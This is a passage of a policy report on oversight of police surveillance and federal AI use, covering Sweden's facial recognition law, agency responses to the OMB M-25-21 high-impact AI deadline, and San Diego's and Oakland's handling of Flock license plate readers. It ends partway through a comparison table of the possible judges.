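Sweden has now passed such a law. It took effect on 1 July 2026, the day Virginia's law expired, according to the Swedish parliament's announcement, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. The law covers roughly the three purposes in the Act, including finding people already sentenced for serious crimes, and requires that the technology be "absolutely necessary". Sweden's privacy authority will supervise its use. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* put the decision in the context of gang shootings that had killed 23 bystanders in three years, and counted Sweden among a growing number of European states that have authorised the technology.

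The Riksdag says that a prosecutor or a court may approve a search. The Act requires approval from a judicial or independent authority, but prosecutors work closely with the police on the cases in which they would be asked to approve searches. Whether Swedish prosecutors are independent enough will matter more in practice than the list of permitted crimes, because it determines who can refuse a search.

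Critics doubt that Article 5 is as strict as it sounds. A contributor to the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog argues that the exceptions may legitimise scanning for people who are merely "targeted", a vague term, and not formally suspects. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition objects to surveillance ordinances on similar grounds. Campaigners can seek national bans, because the Act lets member states forbid live use completely, as EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* explains.

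The prohibition also has limits that American cases have already tested. It does not cover searches of recorded footage or still photos, which the Act regulates separately and less strictly. It covers private bodies acting on behalf of the police but not those looking for crime on their own behalf. A private network like Project NOLA's would be close to the line between the two.

### Who has to act

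The important difference between these pauses is who must win a decision to change the situation.

| Pause | What was to end it | What happened | If nobody acts now |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, police body cameras | A date | It lapsed, and a bill to revive it stalled | State law does not bring the pause back |
| New York, schools | A study, then an official's order | The commissioner kept the prohibition for facial recognition and freed most other biometrics | Facial recognition stays illegal in schools |
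| Virginia, local and campus police | A statute | Legislators passed one in 2022, and it expired in 2026 | Police may not buy or deploy the technology |
| Amazon | One year, later no stated end | The company extended it | The company can resume sales when it likes |
| Microsoft | A national law | No law came | The company can resume sales when it likes |
| European Union, live police use | A national law, then permission for each use | Sweden legislated in 2026 | Use stays illegal in any state without its own law |

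In California, the pause would end unless its supporters won a new vote, so police organisations only had to block that vote. In Virginia, supporters of facial recognition had to get a bill through both chambers, and they accepted rules that included criminal penalties, published policies and annual reports. The two states differed in other ways, and two cases prove little, but it seems likely that Virginia's starting point helped, because a police force that already has permission has little reason to bargain for rules.

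Keeping the technology off by default also has a drawback. Virginia's local police lost their authority in July, although no one had found that the 2022 rules had failed. If either of the departments with open investigations was still using the software, it had to stop, whatever the merits of its case. Defenders of the ban can correctly reply that the legislature had four years' notice and could have renewed the law with a single vote. But a legislature may also let a law expire because so few departments would complain, and that would not show whether the rules were adequate.

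It also helps to assign someone to produce whatever the pause is meant to allow time for. New York named an office to write the study and an official to make the decision, and both did so, though late. Virginia told a state agency to report eight months before the state's law expired. Amazon and Microsoft, by contrast, waited for Congress to act, though it had not promised to.

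## What happened when US federal agencies had to comply or stop?

A federal rule let agencies keep using risky AI systems only if they put safeguards in place by 3 April 2026. This was more forgiving than Virginia's 2021 law, which made police departments stop using facial recognition no matter how carefully they used it. Some federal agencies documented their safeguards, a few withdrew systems, and others decided that their systems were not risky enough for the rule to apply.

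### The rule

The rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Most of the memo, usually called M-25-21, urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets conditions for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights or privacy, access to things like housing, credit and jobs, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or sensitive government assets. A system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

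The memo lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. For every high-impact system, the agency must:

1. test it before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
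2. write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, which a colleague who did not help develop the system reviews and an official signs to accept the risk;
3. monitor it for harm and for changes in performance;
4. train the staff who act on its output;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm;
6. offer people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
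7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days to document all this, and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact system that fell short. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The chief AI officer can also waive a particular safeguard after concluding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must make that decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year.

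Under the federal rule, the agency that runs a system also decides whether it is high-impact, whether its safeguards are good enough and whether to waive them, whereas in Berkeley the council decides on equipment the police want. OMB can ask for the records, but the memo gives the public no rights, so nobody could sue under it as Detroit's residents did under their ordinance. The memo also does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards.

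Agencies had more than a year to prepare, because the Biden administration had issued a similar memo, M-24-10, in March 2024. According to Just Security, a law and policy forum, it required agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI affecting people's rights or safety from December 2024, and to stop using any system that could not comply. OMB approved short extensions for five systems at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology. The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 but kept many of its safeguards, so Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, counts the preparation time from March 2024 and calls it "a pretty decent runway".

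### The April deadline

Around the deadline, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has more high-impact AI than any other agency, gave the fullest response. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include helping doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It took four others out of deployment by retiring them or moving them back to an earlier stage.

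The Department of Labor said it had no non-compliant system running, and that it had paused or discontinued any that fell short. Its inventory, the list of AI uses that each agency must publish, showed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. Labor's earlier inventory had not given risk levels, so the two lists don't show how many risky systems it stopped, if any.

At other agencies, the published records did not quite match the agencies' assurances. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and the independent review was incomplete. The State Department's records had no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. A strict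 reading of the memo required the EPA to switch that system off, but the agency described its work as "underway".

The EPA also relabelled a records management system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The General Services Administration said it had not had to terminate anything, but its inventory did not grade uses by risk.

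The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services (HHS), Justice, and Homeland Security (DHS) neither answered the reporters nor posted an update. DHS was running some of the most disputed high-impact systems, including Mobile Fortify, the app immigration officers use to scan faces. A partial government shutdown had limited the department for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected that as an excuse because officials knew the deadline was coming.

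### Safeguard, stop, relabel or waive

An agency that classifies its own systems can meet a comply-or-stop rule in four ways, which protect the public to very different degrees.

| Response | What the agency has to do | Safeguards that remain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Document all seven practices | All seven | VA's 90 deployed uses |
| Stop | Retire the system or take it out of deployment | None needed while it is off | VA's four withdrawn uses |
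| Relabel | Decide that the system is not high-impact, with a written reason if it is a listed use | None required | EPA's records system |
| Waive | Assess the risk in writing, report to OMB and renew yearly | All except those waived | A document search tool at Los Alamos |

An agency that wants to avoid the requirements has little reason to ask for a waiver, because relabelling a system takes less work and removes more safeguards. A waiver normally exempts a system from particular safeguards, and the chief AI officer has to sign it and defend it to OMB. Relabelling removes all seven, often with only a sentence or two of justification.

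The numbers fit this reasoning. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. Waivers were rare, and the April inquiry described only one. Los Alamos National Laboratory had waived the independent review for a tool that finds lessons in old documents, although it had also classed the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

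Agencies often relabel uses honestly, though. An office assistant that drafts emails is not the principal basis for many decisions, and Energy was probably right to take Copilot off the list. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label under the new memo and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained one. If agencies had set out to empty the category, far more than 15 per cent would have lost the label.

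The kinds of uses that dropped out are more worrying than how many did. They include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that triages threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. But a tool that sorts threats can strongly influence which ones agents read first, even if it is not the principal basis for what they do next.

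The wording of the 2025 memo, M-25-21, makes this argument easier. Both memos use "a principal basis" in their definitions, but the 2024 memo presumed that a listed use was covered if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The 2025 presumption applies only if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. It therefore depends on the point it was supposed to settle, and an official who doubts that the AI is a principal basis can say the presumption never applied. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

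HHS is an extreme example of the narrow reading. It listed nearly 450 AI uses, more than any other agency, but classed only two as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. High-impact uses made up 23 per cent of the total at DHS, 36 per cent at Justice and 59 per cent at VA. HHS also listed both of its high-impact uses as not yet deployed, so by its own classification it had almost nothing to safeguard or switch off on 3 April.

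The 2024 inventory described an HHS AI tool that would recommend which "notices of concern" to deal with first, and flagged it as needing safeguards. These notices are reports about the safety of children whom the government has released to sponsors. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry under a different name, which lists only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. HHS presumed that this use was high-impact, then decided it was not. The published entries don't show whether the department removed the ranking function or only rewrote the description. If it removed the function, the new label is reasonable. If it didn't, children's cases may still depend on a ranking that nobody has to test.

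### Homeland Security's late inventory

DHS posted its updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had generally filled in the safeguard sections for them, so the deadline had some effect even on an agency that missed it. But the memo required DHS to switch off any deployed system that lacked the safeguards on 3 April, and the inventory does not show whether the safeguards existed then or were added later while the systems kept running.

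Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, relabelled an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard entries it had previously filled in. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that when DHS decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". The memo requires agencies to publish a justification for each such decision, so the missing reason looks like a breach in itself. DHS did give a reason, which people can read and dispute, for a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud. It said that officers use the database only as an advanced search.

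DHS also reclassified a deployed tool as a pilot, a route the table above leaves out. Its immigration agency, ICE, moved its licence plate tool from deployment back to "pilot" and deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". The department's own records list the tool as in operation from September 2025. Under an earlier arrangement, OMB gave DHS extra time in 2024, but M-25-21 has no procedure for extending the deadline, so an agency that needs a few more months has an incentive to call a working system a pilot. The memo requires pilots to be limited in scale and duration but sets no maximum for either.

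Some changes went the other way. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified its Answer Engine screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, although it marked the appeal process as not applicable. ICE retired a tool called Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had scored immigrants awaiting a decision from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It also retired an AI résumé screener it had first deployed in January. These retirements may be the best evidence that a comply-or-stop rule can end a risky use, but nobody outside DHS knows whether the rule caused them. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies federal AI at Brookings, guessed that Hurricane Score had simply not been much help.

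### What an inventory can and cannot reveal

Outside researchers could catch these changes by comparing successive versions of the inventories that agencies publish. Inventories can show that a system exists, how it is labelled, whether the agency calls it deployed, and when any of these change. They are a good way to find relabelling if a system keeps the same name or identification number, which not every agency ensures.

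The agencies' AI inventories are a poor way to find out whether a safeguard works. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about risk. A blank field can mean that nobody tested the system, or that somebody tested it and did not record it. Even when the field is filled in, a careful test and a hasty one may look much the same. Friedler noticed that VA had published more detail about protecting veterans in 2024 than in its 2025 release, and could not tell whether VA was taking less care or only disclosing less.

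Inventories also omit many AI uses, some of them lawfully. The Defense Department need not list individual uses, and agencies may withhold sensitive ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had access to the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) internal list. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the list held 126 active uses in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could see fewer than half.

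Auditors found that 62 entries on the internal list had at least one quality problem, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Several tools that gather online information to help build criminal cases were missing, although OMB presumes that many law enforcement uses are high-impact. The IRS could not apply a deadline to these tools because they were not on the list. In early 2025, it had stopped checking the quality of entries because of staff cuts. Its February 2026 policy brought back a team of internal experts to review high-impact uses, and the agency accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

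The Small Business Administration (SBA) paused all its AI in March 2025 until it could review its uses and update its policies. The pause was still in force in April 2026, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*. Like New York's pause on biometrics in schools, it was meant to last until certain work was finished. But during the pause, the SBA started seven pilots and early projects, which officials said did not yet involve end users. It published its first AI inventory in March 2026, after missing the requirement for years. In one earlier period, it had reported nothing because officials had not looked for AI outside the information technology office.

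In April 2026 the SBA was among the agencies that reported no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the agency's inspector general found in September that it had no process for identifying them. The agency had also omitted from its inventory a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general has the better case, since OMB's list names both loans and the detection of fraud against government services. A properly certified pilot would be exempt from the safeguards, but the agency would still have to include it in the inventory.

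The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations. They include convening an AI governance board, which OMB had expected within 90 days of its memo, and writing a policy on generative AI. Several of the agency's policies were still unfinished eighteen months after it paused its AI to put them in order.

### New guidance on hiring

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that several common uses of AI in recruitment are generally not high-impact. These include writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and checking files before an offer, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact.

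OPM's memo is hard to reconcile with OMB's list, which names pre-employment screening and hiring. OPM answers that the list only creates a presumption. It argues that if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, so the AI is generally not its principal basis. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a system, because OMB's memo rules that out.

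This position is coherent, but it depends on officials doing the review properly. Agencies presumably use AI to evaluate applicants in order to save time, and an official who reads every application and works through the AI's reasoning saves little. In a busy office, the official is more likely to read the AI's summary and recommendation and check a few files. The AI may then decide in practice who gets an interview, while the use would still be labeled as if the official had decided. An inventory would not show whether officials were reviewing applications fully or relying on the AI.

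Anex-Ries welcomed the clarity of the guidance but found its treatment of applicant evaluations striking, since summaries and recommendations are likely to strongly influence who gets hired. DHS has applied similar reasoning to enforcement. FedScoop reported that the department classed ELITE, a Palantir tool for generating leads, as not high-impact because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data". Officers need an address to visit someone's home, even though it may be only one input to the decision to go there.

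OPM also reminded agencies that they can still adopt a tool labeled high-impact, which weakens the case for avoiding the label. An agency can use high-impact AI to assess applicants as long as it tests the system first, watches for bias and, when appropriate, gives rejected applicants a way to appeal.

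## Who should judge whether governance is adequate, and by what test?

Federal agencies judged their own safeguards, and some avoided the work by deciding that their systems were not risky. The natural remedy is to have someone else judge, such as an advisory board, an elected council, a court, state officials, the company that sells the system, or an outside government. These judges differ in how well they can check the three things that "adequate" can mean: written rules, the capacity to apply them, and what officers do in practice.

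Oakland and San Diego each have a surveillance ordinance with an advisory board and a yearly review, and both cities used Flock's licence plate readers. In autumn 2025 both boards advised against the readers, but in December both councils approved them. A year later San Diego had switched its readers off, while Oakland's board had endorsed the ones in Oakland.

### Advisory boards

San Diego's Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance requires the city's Privacy Advisory Board to review each approved technology every year. The board must consider whether the benefits outweigh the costs, whether the city is safeguarding civil rights and civil liberties, and whether use should continue, stop or change. Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission applies nearly the same test, which staff set out in its June *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Both bodies review technologies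 already in use, so they can in principle examine how the city uses a technology as well as how it planned to use it.

San Diego's board made good use of that chance on 5 November 2025, when it gave the council two pieces of advice. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department’s Revised ALPR* (2025) recommended approving the police's improved use policy, subject to some changes. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department’s Amended 2025* (2025) recommended that the city stop using the readers until it had made four fixes:

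1. Flock should confirm in writing, at least once a year, that it had followed the city's policy, had shared no data beyond what the police had reported, and had suffered no breaches.
2. A qualified person should regularly review Flock's security audits.
3. The police should summarise residents' complaints and answer them.
4. The police and the city's IT department should write down which of them is responsible for what.

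The two recommendations are consistent. The board thought the rules were nearly good enough but doubted that the city could apply them or would know if somebody broke them. The audit report Flock had supplied did not cover privacy, and nobody at the city seemed to be reading such reports. The city also had no paid professional privacy staff. The access logs probably covered only the police's own portion of Flock's system, which runs on Amazon's servers, so the board saw no practical way to confirm independently whether outsiders had reached the data.

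Its remedy for being unable to check the vendor, Flock, was to ask for a letter. This is common commercial practice, and the city could act on a false statement, but the letter would be weak evidence because Flock would be vouching for itself.

The board found comparing costs and benefits hardest, because the city lacked historical data. The police reported that the readers had helped in 11 homicide investigations, and the board asked how many homicides the city has each year. San Francisco's auditors had the same problem.

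The board did influence the rules. Scott Wahl, the police chief, told the council that the department had expanded its audits, improved its public reporting and tightened its limits on sharing after months of work with the board. But a council committee voted unanimously a week later to ignore the board's advice to stop, according to 10News. In 2023, the board had also advised rejecting the readers because the police had not supplied information that the ordinance requires, OB Rag (2023) reported. The council approved them 6–3, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025).

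An advisory board also sees only what others send it. In December 2025 San Diego's police signed a contract for a free one-year pilot of Nova, the Flock investigative tool that Berkeley's police also wanted. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the board learned of the contract four months later, from Axios. The police said that Nova was exempt because it analyses data from technology the council had already approved. The department had never switched Nova on and no longer planned to. "If something is exempt it never gets to us," said Tim Blood, who chaired the board. The first judge is therefore whoever decides what the ordinance covers, which in this case was the police department.

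Workload is also a problem for review boards. StateScoop reported that San Diego had more than 300 existing technologies awaiting review when its council extended the deadline to September 2026. A board that reviewed one a week would need about six years to get through them.

Oakland's commission shows how a heavy agenda can limit scrutiny. At its meeting on 4 June 2026, it found six times, each by 5 votes to 0, that a technology's benefits outweighed its costs and that rights were safe. The draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July record no discussion of four of these findings. One of the four concerned video transmitters that, according to the June agenda, the police had not used in 2025. It is hard to see how the benefits of unused equipment could outweigh its costs, or what evidence the commission could have weighed.

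The plate readers were another of the six. The commissioners did discuss them and asked the police to report next year on how well a new data-sharing power had worked. The finding was still a sharp change from October 2025, when the commission voted 4–2 against the police's plan to expand the Flock network. Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) attributed that vote to worries about data sharing and whether the vendor could be trusted.

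The two votes were on different questions, one about a larger network and the other about the past year's use. The commission had also shrunk from seven commissioners on the roll in April 2026 to five in June. Five is the minimum for a meeting, so a single absence in June would have stopped the commission from acting. Lou Katz, one of the two who had left, had cast the only vote against a report in April.

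On 2 July, four weeks after the favourable finding, the police briefed the commission about the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the partnership that runs face searches for police in the region. According to the draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2026) for September, the centre searched Oakland's Flock data 374 times between October 2024 and November 2025, and 226 of those searches related to the ATF, the federal firearms agency. The centre had also let another intelligence network search on its behalf. The police concluded that some of the searches broke the state law against sharing plate data outside California's own agencies.

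The police had discovered this themselves in an internal audit. They cut off the centre's access in November 2025 and later refused to restore it, which is a point in favour of self-policing. But the searches mostly took place in the year for which the commission had just found that civil liberties were safe, and there is no mention of them in the June minutes. The commission accepted the briefing and asked for more detail in the next annual report.

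Advisory boards are still worth having. In April, Oakland's commission noticed that the police had included a request to change software vendors in an annual report. It struck out the request and recommended that any new vendor be bound by the existing policy. A council member with a full agenda could easily have missed the request. Advisory boards are good at reading documents closely, but they depend on the agency for evidence and need the council to act on their recommendations.

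### Elected councils

The democratic argument behind surveillance ordinances makes the council the proper judge. Residents can vote its members out, and its decisions bind the police. Unlike a privacy board, it is responsible for crime as well as privacy, so it has to weigh both.

Oakland's council used that authority to overrule its commission. On 18 November 2025 its public safety committee split 2–2 on the Flock proposal. Piedmont Exedra reported that observers expected an amended version to return to the same committee. Another committee instead sent the proposal straight to the full council, which heard 145 speakers and approved it 7–1. The two-year, $2.25 million contract covered 290 plate readers, 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom, and links to privately owned cameras.

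The earlier opposition had an effect. Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, wrote amendments with a colleague, Charlene Wang, that added safeguards against sharing data outside California and required five independent compliance audits during the contract. Brown then voted yes. Janani Ramachandran, another member, called herself a sceptic of Flock but said, "we really need this." Oakland had 509 police officers when a study recommended 877, and the police credited the readers with 98 arrests since July 2024.

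Eight months later the city had still not signed the contract, according to a local reporter who had confirmed this with the police and was interviewed in the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). The five audits were to run over the contract's two-year term, so they had probably not begun. The council had judged the governance adequate partly because of safeguards that did not yet exist.

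San Diego's council reached the opposite result by a longer route.

| Stage | Oakland | San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Board's advice, autumn 2025 | Against expansion, 4–2 | Stop until the city makes four fixes |
| Committee, November 2025 | Tied 2–2 | Unanimous vote to ignore the advice |
| Full council, December 2025 | Approved the contract, 7–1 | Approved the use policy, 5–3 |
| Mid-2026 | Commission found rights safeguarded, 5–0 | Council majority kept the contract |
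| Later in 2026 | Contract still unsigned in August | Council ended the programme in November, 7–0 |

Times of San Diego (2025) reported that Councilmember Raul Campillo defended the San Diego policy in December 2025 by saying it offered more data protection than almost anyone in the room used in their own lives. Campillo withdrew that support eleven months later. On 12 November 2026, news broke that police had allegedly used Flock during an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer was allegedly involved. The council voted four days later.

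*San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS account reposted by PANA, an immigrant rights group that campaigned against the cameras, lets us separate the ordinance's role from the scandal's. The ordinance gave the council the occasion and the power to act, but not the reason. Its yearly review lets the council renegotiate, cancel or alter its approval of a technology, and the council president moved the review up from December. One member, Stephen Whitburn, had already changed sides in October because immigrant families feared that federal agents were using the cameras. McWhinney (2026) reports in *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* that a committee voted that month to advance cancellation. The misuse allegations then won over Campillo, which made a 6–3 majority likely, enough to override a veto.

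The council could probably have ended the contract without the ordinance, but the yearly review meant the programme needed a fresh vote to continue. The mayor's office had acknowledged this in 2025 in Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader*, which said continued use depended on approval of the annual report.

The city also stopped using the system quickly. By noon the day after the vote, all officers except two administrators had lost access, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reposted San Diego Union-Tribune story. The city kept data already saved as evidence and arranged for Flock to delete the rest. Switching off the system was not technically hard in San Diego, though switching off a system already in use may be politically hard.

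The vote is an awkward test of governance, though. The written policy that members praised in December 2025 did not need to change for them to lose faith in it. Mayor Todd Gloria, who had said in October that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals", concluded in November that "safeguards alone are not enough." Members were judging whether they trusted the police, the vendor and the federal government. Elected officials can legitimately judge that, but their answer depended heavily on that week's news. If the tracking had stayed secret until January, the annual review would probably have gone ahead in December with at least a closer vote.

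### Courts

Judges are less exposed to the news, and they have to give reasons. The Michigan judges had no standard for judging Detroit's impact report, but British judges could apply human rights law, which requires any interference with private life to be "in accordance with the law". This means the rules must be clear and must limit officials' discretion.

South Wales Police began trying live facial recognition in 2017. The system deleted faces that did not match its watch list. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the use of the system after coming within range of the cameras twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. The High Court rejected his claim, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of five grounds in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*.

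The court's first ground was that individual officers had too much discretion. The police had legal powers, a national code on surveillance cameras and policies of their own, but together these still left it largely to individual officers to decide whom to put on the watch list and where to send the cameras. The second ground was that the police's data protection assessment had not dealt properly with the resulting risks.

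The third was about equality law, and it bears directly on San Diego's difficulty with Flock. The police had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex, and the manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges understood the reasons for secrecy but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty to check. They did not find that the software was biased. On their reasoning, a public body that relies on a vendor's word has not met this duty, even if the vendor turns out to be right.

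Bridges lost on proportionality because the court accepted that the intrusion on one passer-by was slight compared with the potential benefits. The police could therefore return to using the technology once they had written better rules, and the ruling is best understood as a readiness condition that the judges found in existing law. Its test can also be used elsewhere, because a reviewer can tell from reading a policy whether it limits who may be searched for and where, but not whether it is "adequate".

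The weakness of relying on a court is timing, as two years and eight months passed between the first scan and the ruling, and the police were free to use the system for most of that time. A court also needs someone willing to sue, and may need that person to monitor compliance after the case ends. Brian Hofer, a former chair of Oakland's privacy commission, and the advocacy group Secure Justice sued the city in 2021 over its sharing of license plate data, and the parties settled in 2024. They sued the city again in November 2025. According to Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers*, the petition alleges that the city broke its new rules from the day they took effect, and that outside agencies had searched the data millions of times.

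Those are one side's allegations. The petition's figure is far larger than the 374 searches that the police attributed to the regional centre, but the petition covers every outside agency. The dispute still shows why a court order or settlement is a poor way to supervise daily use. A former commissioner who had spent years advising the city concluded that suing was the way to find out what it was doing and to change it, and sued twice.

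### State officials

State officials can investigate without waiting for a resident to sue, and they don't answer to the city. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) gives two examples. In August 2025 Illinois's secretary of state found in an audit that Flock had broken state law by letting US border officers access Illinois license plate data. Two months later California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon, alleging that it had systematically shared plate data with federal agencies.

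These officials have the legal power to examine actual practice, which most local boards lack. They also apply a definite rule. California's law forbids sharing license plate data with agencies outside the state, so an investigator who has the logs can determine whether an agency broke the law without weighing crime control against privacy.

That rule's narrowness also limits what they can judge. A city could keep its data entirely within California and still use the cameras to track a police officer's private life, as San Diego's police allegedly did. One state office also has to watch hundreds of local agencies, and it usually acts after the harm. New York provides a rare case of a state official judging in advance, because its education commissioner had to decide before any school could use biometric tools. This was manageable partly because the commissioner made one decision for the whole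 state instead of assessing each school.

### Sellers

A seller's one advantage over any public judge is that it can see and control its product in every city at once. If Flock switched off federal searches by default, it would also protect towns that have no ordinance, privacy board or lawyer. The Amazon and Microsoft pledges on facial recognition likewise reached police departments that no local law covered.

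The same control can work against the customer, as it did with Flock. In early 2026, police in Mountain View, California, discovered that a statewide search feature had been on for 29 of their 30 cameras since installation. Over more than a year, more than 250 agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches. According to Berkeley's police board, Flock had enabled the feature without telling the Mountain View police. Their chief shut the cameras down and said he no longer had confidence in Flock.

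The board traced such incidents to Flock's business model. Each new agency that shares data makes the service more valuable to the others, so the company gains from open settings. That is an inference about motive, and Berkeley's own staff blamed permissive defaults. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since a company chooses its defaults.

The contract Flock offered Berkeley left some decisions to the company's own judgment. By the board's reading, Flock could upgrade its platform without the city's consent whenever it thought this necessary to stay competitive. It could also end the agreement if Berkeley became involved in an indictment or scandal that might harm Flock's reputation. Berkeley had no matching right if Flock broke the law. The city could leave early only if it proved a material breach that Flock then failed to fix within 30 days, or if Flock became insolvent or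 closed. Flock's total liability was limited to about a year's fees, which the board put at $65,000 to $80,000 for each programme.

Some of this is ordinary commercial drafting, and the city manager could point to terms that favoured Berkeley, including its ownership of the data. The board was also arguing for changes. It asked for nine, including a requirement that Flock get the city's written consent before turning on or expanding any feature that affects who can see the data. That request suggests a sensible role for sellers, since a contract can require them to build safeguards that nobody else can. But a seller that judges whether a customer's governance is good enough loses revenue whenever it says no. Flock's right to withdraw protected the company's reputation and made no mention of the residents whom the cameras record.

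### Outside governments

Every judge discussed so far belongs to the place that uses the system or does business with it. The European Union has long judged other countries' governance from outside. EU law restricts companies from sending personal data abroad, but data can flow freely to a country whose protection the European Commission, the EU's executive, has found "adequate". The Commission must consider whether people have enforceable rights, whether an independent regulator works effectively, and what the country's laws say, including on security agencies' access to data. It must review each decision at least every four years.

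The EU's adequacy test for data protection abroad is close to a readiness condition for a whole country. The EU's Court of Justice has defined "adequate" protection as "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not necessarily identical. This comparison makes the test workable because some governments already meet the standard. It is demanding but possible to meet, unlike the certainty that the UN called for in parts of its 2021 report.

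The test has been difficult to apply to the United States. In 2000 the Commission approved Safe Harbour, an arrangement under which American companies promised to follow privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged it after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, and the court struck it down in 2015. The companies' promises did not bind the US government, whose security demands overrode them, and the Commission had not established that American law limited those demands.

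The replacement, Privacy Shield, included an official who would handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The court struck down the arrangement in 2020 too, partly because the official was not independent enough and could not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies. The Commission adopted a third one in 2023.

The Commission had strong reasons to approve the transfers both times, because much transatlantic business depends on the data. The first decision stood for 15 years and the second for four, and data flowed throughout. It kept flowing after the rulings because many companies turned to standard contracts, which EU law also allows. An outside judge can therefore be independent of the government it assesses and still be under pressure to approve it. The Commission's decisions were overturned by a second judge, the EU's Court of Justice, which had no stake in the trade.

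The European court mostly examined laws and institutions, and asked whether an affected person could complain to a body with the power to issue binding orders. It did not need to count how often US agencies had misused Europeans' data. The test is therefore practical for outsiders, who will rarely get the logs, but a country could pass it while its officials ignored the rules.

An outside test of this kind could set a minimum standard for cities while preserving the local choice that Crump defends. A state office might certify that a city has a policy limiting who may be searched for, a named person to review the logs, and a way for residents to complain. The council would still decide whether it wanted the cameras. Small towns would find certification expensive, and some would give up the technology for that reason alone.

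### Which judge for which test

The judges are strong in different places, and none of them can check everything.

| Judge | Written rules | Capacity to apply them | Actual practice | Main weakness |
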